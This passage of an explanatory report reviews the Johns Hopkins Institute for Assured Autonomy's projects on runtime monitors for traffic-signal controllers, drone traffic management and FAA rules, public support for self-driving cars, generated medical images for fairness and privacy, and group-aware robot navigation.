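LaPointe and colleagues describe the aim of RADICS as the safety of "city-scale critical infrastructure systems", which are far larger than four intersections. In a review of reinforcement learning for traffic signals, Chen (2022) notes that all cars are identical in most simulations, although real cars share the road with pedestrians, buses and emergency vehicles.

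The average speed of cars is a poor measure of safety on such a street. If 100 cars move at 6 metres per second and another ten are stuck at a red light, the average is still about 5.5, well above both of RADICS's thresholds, even though one of the ten could be an ambulance. A city would need separate limits, such as a maximum wait for each road and crossing, and the monitor would have to check all of them.

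Although the project's name includes the word "distributed", a single network ran the whole grid in the experiment. Wheatman and colleagues hoped to give each traffic light its own RADICS, with the lights switching both individually and together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a similar distributed version of Simplex, in which every agent has its own safeguard and the safety of the whole system follows from how these safeguards interact. This is difficult in traffic because an intersection can keep its own cars moving by sending them to a neighbour that is already full. Each light would therefore need a limit on the cars it passes on as well as on its own queue.

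Sookoor returned to the subject in *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022). Two of his co-authors, Nicolas Sarfaraz and Sebastián Zanlongo, also worked on the institute's drone research, so the pillar's two teams evidently had some contact. The paper is two pages long, which leaves little room for the larger case study that the RADICS team had planned. No account of a city-scale test has been found.

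Other work has also advanced runtime assurance. Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to prove the fallback safe in advance, because their monitor checks the fallback's planned moves during operation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which predates RADICS, retrains the learned controller after a mistake, whereas RADICS leaves the network unchanged, so the same traffic would make it fail again. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the approach to perception, where a learned program and a safety program interpret sensor data together. This matters for vehicles because a fallback cannot brake for a pedestrian that nothing has detected.

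*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats full verification as out of reach for realistic systems with learned components, and uses runtime assurance to limit what a learned controller may do.

### Managing drone traffic

Lanier Watkins of APL and Louis Whitcomb of the Whiting School led the airspace project, which focused on drones flying below 400 feet. According to Johns Hopkins APL, they planned to simulate traffic management systems that schedule flights, avoid obstacles and identify rogue aircraft. They also promised recommendations for policy and safety standards.

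Different companies design the drones and navigation software that have to operate in the same airspace. Joshua Silbermann, a member of the team, warned in an August 2021 press release from Johns Hopkins APL that problems may emerge only when these systems start to operate together. According to the release, the work is an offshoot of APL's decades of collaboration with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and the institute funded the initial research, which the team presented at a conference in June 2021.

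*The Roles of Autonomy and Assurance in the Future of Uncrewed Aircraft* (Watkins, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) is Watkins and Whitcomb's fullest published study, and its authors and subject match those of the seed project. Magill (2023) reports in *Clearing the Skies* that the researchers simulated hundreds of thousands of scenarios with imperfect sensors and rogue drones. To keep drones apart, they combined route planning, flight scheduling and in-flight obstacle avoidance. Both the advance planning and the in-flight avoidance reduced collisions and countered the effect of the rogue drones. Earlier studies had found that such automation can delay missions.

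The researchers conclude that the best way to keep a crowded airspace safe is probably to replace human operators with automation. They cite a forecast of 65,000 drone take-offs and landings an hour by 2035, compared with about 300 flights an hour at the busiest US airports. The comparison is loose because the drone figure seems to be a total for all drones, while the other is for single airports, but people clearly could not direct that many drone flights one by one.

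This is hard to reconcile with the pillar's requirement that people be able to understand and override autonomous systems. A person who cannot direct 65,000 flights an hour cannot review that many automated decisions either. People could still close an area or ground a fleet, but they would need to know when to do so.

The team's answer was another monitor, which Watkins told Magill checks that the algorithm's output is acceptable for the given input. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "these drones are close together" can be partly true. *Assuring Autonomous UAS Traffic Management Systems* (Hamilton, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of monitoring as explainable. Rules in such terms would be easier for a supervisor to follow than a neural network's weights. But someone has to write the rules, and Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms may have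 unknown failure states. Rules written for known dangers could miss those.

### The US rules in 2026

Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reports that, in related work for the FAA, its analysts ran more than 450,000 simulations, equal to 94 million flight hours, to study two drone safeguards. Strategic deconfliction keeps drones from receiving overlapping flight paths before take-off, and conformance monitoring alerts the operator when a drone leaves its planned path. APL says the findings directly shaped the FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would require both safeguards in certain airspace.

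Credit for this work goes to APL rather than the institute, which APL's account does not mention. The work took about seven years, so it probably began before the institute existed. Some of the same people were involved with both, however. Zanlongo, who managed the research, had also worked with Watkins, and he and two other members of Watkins's team joined Airbus researchers in a related study by Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023).

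APL's most important finding was that deconfliction loses most of its benefit if 25% of operators opt out. Much of this loss follows from simple arithmetic. If 75% of drones take part and meet at random, both drones take part in only 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of encounters, and shared flight plans give no protection in the other 44%. The simulated loss was larger than 44%, so voluntary participation is unlikely to be enough.

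Drone operators can already share flight data. Unmanned Airspace's *Virginia Tech helps operationalise first UTM in the United States* reports that traffic management services are available under an industry-governed framework. The proposed rule would make participation compulsory in designated airspace. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* explains that the rule would also allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight nationwide, for which the FAA has so far issued waivers case by case.

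The FAA's final Part 108 rule is due on December 7, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that it had been under White House review since July 10. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and reopened public comments in January 2026 on which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, with exceptions that include areas near airports.

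This is a concrete case of the agenda's problem of older technology. A drone can avoid a small plane more easily if the plane has a transmitter, but the plane's owner may have flown safely without one for decades. APL's finding about participation concerns drones that share flight plans with each other and doesn't settle which side should bear the cost. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

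### The planned demonstrations

Both ecosystem projects produced their main results in simulation. LaPointe and colleagues wanted their demonstrations in vehicles, safe cities and health care to go beyond simulation and to measure progress toward the institute's goals. They planned to choose the specific uses with partner organisations.

A safe-cities demonstration could have put RADICS on real streets, with pedestrians and ambulances. A demonstration with vehicles would have needed a faster safeguard. No known report describes any of the three demonstrations, and it is unclear whether they took place.

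## The policy and governance pillar: rules, fairness and social norms

Engineers can test a system only against stated requirements, and many of these are not theirs to choose. A community may want delivery robots to leave room for wheelchairs, for example, but nobody can test for that until someone sets a minimum width. LaPointe and colleagues see policy and governance as the way to turn social norms and community priorities into requirements. They also expect good policy to help the technology spread, because people want to know that autonomous systems will behave legally, fairly and transparently. In one of the failures they imagine for 2035, the public is so distrustful that none of the useful systems ever goes into service.

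The pillar's three projects dealt with self-driving cars, medical AI and indoor robots.

### Public support for self-driving cars

Tak Igusa, Joshua Mueller, Johnathon Ehsani and Jeff Michael led the vehicle policy project. According to Johns Hopkins APL, they planned to simulate traffic in a Baltimore community under different policies and survey public opinion. They would then create a framework for choosing policies based on both the cars' technical benefits and the benefits people expected from them. The project would also give policy makers and the public simulation tools showing possible harms as well as benefits.

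No publication on the Baltimore simulation has been found, so it is unclear how the team compared policies. The plan implies at least two results for each policy, its simulated effect on traffic and its public support, and these can conflict. A fleet that serves commuters might save more travel time than one that takes older people to clinics, but have less public support. The framework would need a rule for choosing between policies in such cases.

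*Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,265 US adults, conducted in May and June 2022. The paper appears to come from the seed project, since all four of the project's investigators co-wrote it and the subject matches.

At first, 26.4% of respondents supported fully automated cars on the streets of their community. Respondents then read that such cars could provide free or very cheap rides to people who have trouble getting around. Asked to suppose that the cars were widely used to transport older adults, 49.7% supported them. Support was 50.5% when the passengers were people with low incomes and 54.3% when they were people with impaired vision. Ehsani and colleagues describe these results as majority support, but only the last figure is clearly above half, given margins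 of error of about three percentage points.

The increase is large, but the survey had no comparison group that skipped the statement, and the statement included no drawbacks. Some people may also have felt uncomfortable opposing cheap rides for blind people. The answers therefore measure support for a promised benefit, and a city whose robotaxis mostly carry paying commuters should not expect the same level of support.

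Before reading the statement, 48.3% of respondents said self-driving cars would not be safe. The published results don't show whether this share changed, so some people may have come to support cars they still considered dangerous. Ehsani and colleagues note that demonstrating a specific level of safety could take hundreds of millions or even billions of miles of driving. They argue that support may have to come from benefits other than safety, which would also make public opinion more resilient after the inevitable crashes.

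This fits poorly with the idea of assurance as justified confidence, because the statement gave people no new evidence that the cars were safe. Support that survives an accident is useful if the public would otherwise overreact to a rare event, but harmful if the accident reveals a serious fault. The survey is more relevant to the institute's requirement that autonomous systems benefit everyone. Whether a community should accept a risk depends partly on who gains from it, and Ehsani and colleagues suggest that regulators could require operators to reserve a share of trips for people who most need transport. Few jurisdictions had such a requirement.

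### Generating images of missing patients

Philippe Burlina and Yinzhi Cao, who also worked on protecting image recognition, led the project on fairness and privacy. A program that diagnoses disease from images may work badly for groups that rarely appear in its training data. The team generated the missing images with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated. After training, the first network can turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image.

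Joshi and Burlina (2021), in *AI Fairness via Domain Adaptation*, tested this on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. They deliberately excluded all images of African American patients with the disease from the training data. A program trained on such data can learn to treat the typical appearance of an African American patient's retina as a sign of health. The paper's subject and Burlina's authorship match the seed project, but the paper lists no funder.

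They filled the gap in four steps:

1. They trained the image generator on the incomplete data.
2. They trained a classifier to recognise the disease from a code.
3. They took the code of a healthy African American patient's retina and changed it little by little until the classifier detected the disease.
4. They turned the new code into an image and added it to the training data.

A larger study of the same technique, by Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, gives the formula for each small change:

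*new code = old code + γ × ∇ log P(disease | old code)*

The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the estimated (log) probability of disease rises fastest, and γ sets the step size. The step is meant to add signs of disease without changing features such as the blood vessels.

Joshi and Burlina then used 308 real images, divided equally by race and health, to compare programs trained with and without the generated images. Accuracy for African American patients rose from 63.0% to 79.9%, and for white patients from 80.5% to 85.7%. The gap between the groups shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 5.8.

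A further test, on about 614 images from African American patients who all had the disease, was less encouraging. The original program detected the disease in 42.5% of the images and the improved program in 54.2%, so even the improved program missed nearly half. One likely reason is that the classifier and the generator were trained on examples of the disease only from white patients. If the disease looks different in African American patients, the generated images could not show that difference.

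The *TARA* study combined generated images with an additional network trained to predict a patient's skin colour from the diagnostic network's internal data. Training penalises the diagnostic network when these predictions are accurate, so it learns to rely less on skin colour. The study again matches the project in subject and in having Burlina as an author. The table shows its results on 400 images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes.

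| Method | Overall accuracy | Gap between Black and white patients, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 71.8% | 10.5 |
| Generated images only | 73.3% | 7.5 |
| Additional network only | 76.0% | 5.0 |
| Both methods, best version | 78.8% | 0.5 |

The large fall in the gap is uncertain because each gap has a margin of error of eight or nine points. A larger test on 2,400 images confirmed that overall accuracy improved, from 70.0% to 77.5%. But the original gap in that test was only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.7, so there may have been no unfairness to remove.

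The better evidence on fairness comes from a test on photographs of celebrities, in which a model trained without any older women had to tell older people from younger ones. The combined method cut the gap between men and women from 21.7 points to 11.8, with margins of about two. Adjusting the decision threshold for each sex cut it to 0.7, but this required a small set of real photographs of older women, which in this test did more for fairness than generated ones.

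Greater fairness can also conflict with overall accuracy. To compare systems, Paul, Hadzic and colleagues propose the score

*α × (reduction in the gap) + (1 − α) × (gain in overall accuracy)*

where α is the weight given to fairness. In one experiment, a program predicted from survey answers whether technology workers had sought mental health treatment. Adding random noise to the network raised accuracy by 4.6 points but widened the gap between men and women by 3.4. If α is 0.5, the score is 0.6 and the change counts as an improvement. If α is 0.75, the score is −1.4 and the change is for the worse. The researchers say that choosing α is beyond engineering and should involve ethicists and policy makers.

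### Training on data that reveal less

The project's privacy work aimed to prevent membership inference, an attack that uses a trained model to find out whether a particular person's data helped train it. This may reveal that the person was a patient at a certain hospital. The attack works because a model often fits its training images better than new ones.

*Defending Medical Image Diagnostics against Privacy Attacks using Generative Methods* (Paul, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which lists the institute as its funder, describes a scheme for protecting patients whose retinal images are used to develop a diagnostic program. A hospital has an image generator trained on the real images and gives the program's developers only generated ones. Covering up identifying parts of the real images would also protect patients, but the program would then be trained on images unlike those it is used on. To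 avoid near copies, the scheme rejects any generated image that is closer to a real one, pixel by pixel, than the two most similar real images are to each other.

The researchers trained the diagnostic programs on 10,000 real images, deliberately for too long, so that the programs would memorise as much as possible. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an image was in the training data whenever the program diagnoses it correctly. In another, the attacker first trains a similar program to learn how closely such programs fit their training images. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the result of the most successful attack in each case. The "extra defence" blends pairs of training images and discourages the program from treating training images differently from others.

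| Training data | Diagnostic accuracy | Highest attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 73.2% | 66.6% |
| Real images, extra defence | 75.5% | 61.8% |
| 25% real, 75% generated | 73.5% | 55.0% |
| Generated images | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Generated images, extra defence | 73.3% | 50.0% |

When the program was trained on generated images, the attacks did no better than guessing. With the extra defence, it was also as accurate as a program trained on real images without protection. It was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real images with the same defence, which is the fairer comparison. Without the extra defence, the attacks' success rose roughly in line with the share of real images. Paul, Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that each real image exposes only the person it shows. If so, a hospital could release a few important real images and still protect its other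 patients.

The protection may be weaker than the table suggests, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of identity. Two photographs of the same retina can differ greatly in brightness, but the pattern of blood vessels still identifies the patient. The researchers recommend comparing the vessels in future. They also did not compare their method with differential privacy, which adds noise during training and mathematically limits what the program can reveal about any one person.

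The researchers mention that differential privacy can make a program less accurate for some groups than for others. Generated images could have the same effect, since image generators often fail to reproduce the full variety of their training data and may leave out rare kinds of patient. The reported results of the privacy experiment do not include accuracy by race. Testing privacy and fairness together would have been consistent with the institute's objection to piecemeal work.

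### Robots that walk around groups

Chien-Ming Huang and I-Jeng Wang led the project on robots in places such as offices and hospitals. A robot that only avoids collisions may still pass between two people who are talking. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the team planned to model how people move and interact and to try out robots in a test environment. The team was also simulating public policy options and measuring how each affected the robots' performance, pedestrians and compliance with social norms.

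Katyal and colleagues' *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (2020) shows how to include a social boundary in a robot's training. "Policy" here means the robot's learned way of choosing its movements. The paper's subject closely matches the project's, but that alone does not establish that the institute supported the work.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a robot in a simulated crowd whose members form groups. The robot loses reward when it enters a group's convex hull, the area that a rubber band stretched around the group would enclose, according to *TAGA* (2025), a later paper on the same problem. The robot learned to go around groups, while an earlier program called SARL cut through them. It committed significantly fewer violations of social norms, even when nobody told it which pedestrians belonged together. It took longer to reach its goal but moved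 at about the same average speed, presumably because its route was longer. It also let pedestrians walk faster.

It is harder to say how much the robot's social behaviour improved. Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, found no agreed tests or benchmarks in this field. If researchers count violations of the same rule that training penalised, a lower count shows that the robot learned the rule, but not that people are more comfortable around it. The pedestrians' speed is a more independent measure, but the pedestrians are simulated and cannot be annoyed or frightened.

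The rule is also too simple for some situations. A queue across a hospital corridor is a group, and a person with urgent supplies would excuse themselves and walk through it. Katyal and colleagues acknowledge that a robot needs to choose a way of moving that suits the context. However, *TAGA* points out that the norm is built into the trained network, so adding it to an existing robot means retraining it from scratch. Changing the norm would probably also require retraining, which is a drawback if hospitals or cities are to set the norms themselves.

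### Algorithms in a policy pillar

Two of the three projects thus mainly built algorithms. This partly supports the institute's claim that the pillars overlap, because both projects involved decisions that engineers could not make alone. Someone has to choose the weight α and decide when a robot may walk through a group. Under the privacy scheme, a regulator has to define when two images show the same person. Trying to build the systems may have made these questions more specific.

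But the projects mostly left such decisions to others without studying who should make them or how. The pillar is supposed to turn community priorities into requirements, and no project is known to have completed that process. The robot researchers turned a norm into a training penalty, but there is no sign that they asked a community which norms it cared about. The vehicle team surveyed the public, but its published survey did not produce a requirement for the cars. Apart from the suggested share of trips, none of the papers proposes a rule.

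LaPointe's view of ethics may help explain the choice of projects. In *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, Peter Donaldson's interview with her for Uncrewed Systems Technology, she said that most ethical frameworks for AI are less about specific values than about the engineering principles needed for ethical outcomes. She added that technology always has values built into it, and that the worst case is building them in without realising it. The score with α helps here by making at least one value judgement visible.

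### Trust and the conference

LaPointe told Donaldson that the institute's task is both to create trustworthy technology and to build trust in it. The vehicle survey shows that these are separate tasks, since public support rose although the cars had not changed. LaPointe added that different people need different things before they trust a system. A single safety standard may therefore establish that a system is trustworthy without persuading everyone to trust it.

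Her example of technology changing a society comes from Yadua, an island in Fiji where she studied in her early twenties. Motorboats gave the islanders easy access to the main islands, which moved Yadua from a subsistence economy towards a cash economy and disrupted its traditional management of shared resources. Nothing in the story suggests that the boats were faulty, so testing them alone would have missed these effects. This is a good argument for having a policy pillar.

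In 2020, Dahbura told Johns Hopkins APL that courts and finance offices were already using autonomous systems, and that the institute was advocating transparency and the prevention of bias.

The institute also tried to connect researchers in different fields. Together with APL and IEEE, a large professional association for engineers, it launched the IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The first conference took place online in March 2022 and grew out of an internal Johns Hopkins event in 2019. LaPointe said people working on different aspects of assurance tended to be isolated from one another, and that the conference should help them find gaps in their knowledge.

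Lanier Watkins, who chaired the conference, described four levels of autonomy. At level one, a person controls the system directly, and at level four, the system creates and approves its own rules. He said everyone wanted to reach level four right away, but asked how people could then be sure a machine was acting on its user's behalf. The conference was meant to include ethicists and policy makers. However, the organisers named in the announcement came from APL, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Amazon, and none was identified there as a specialist in ethics, law or policy.
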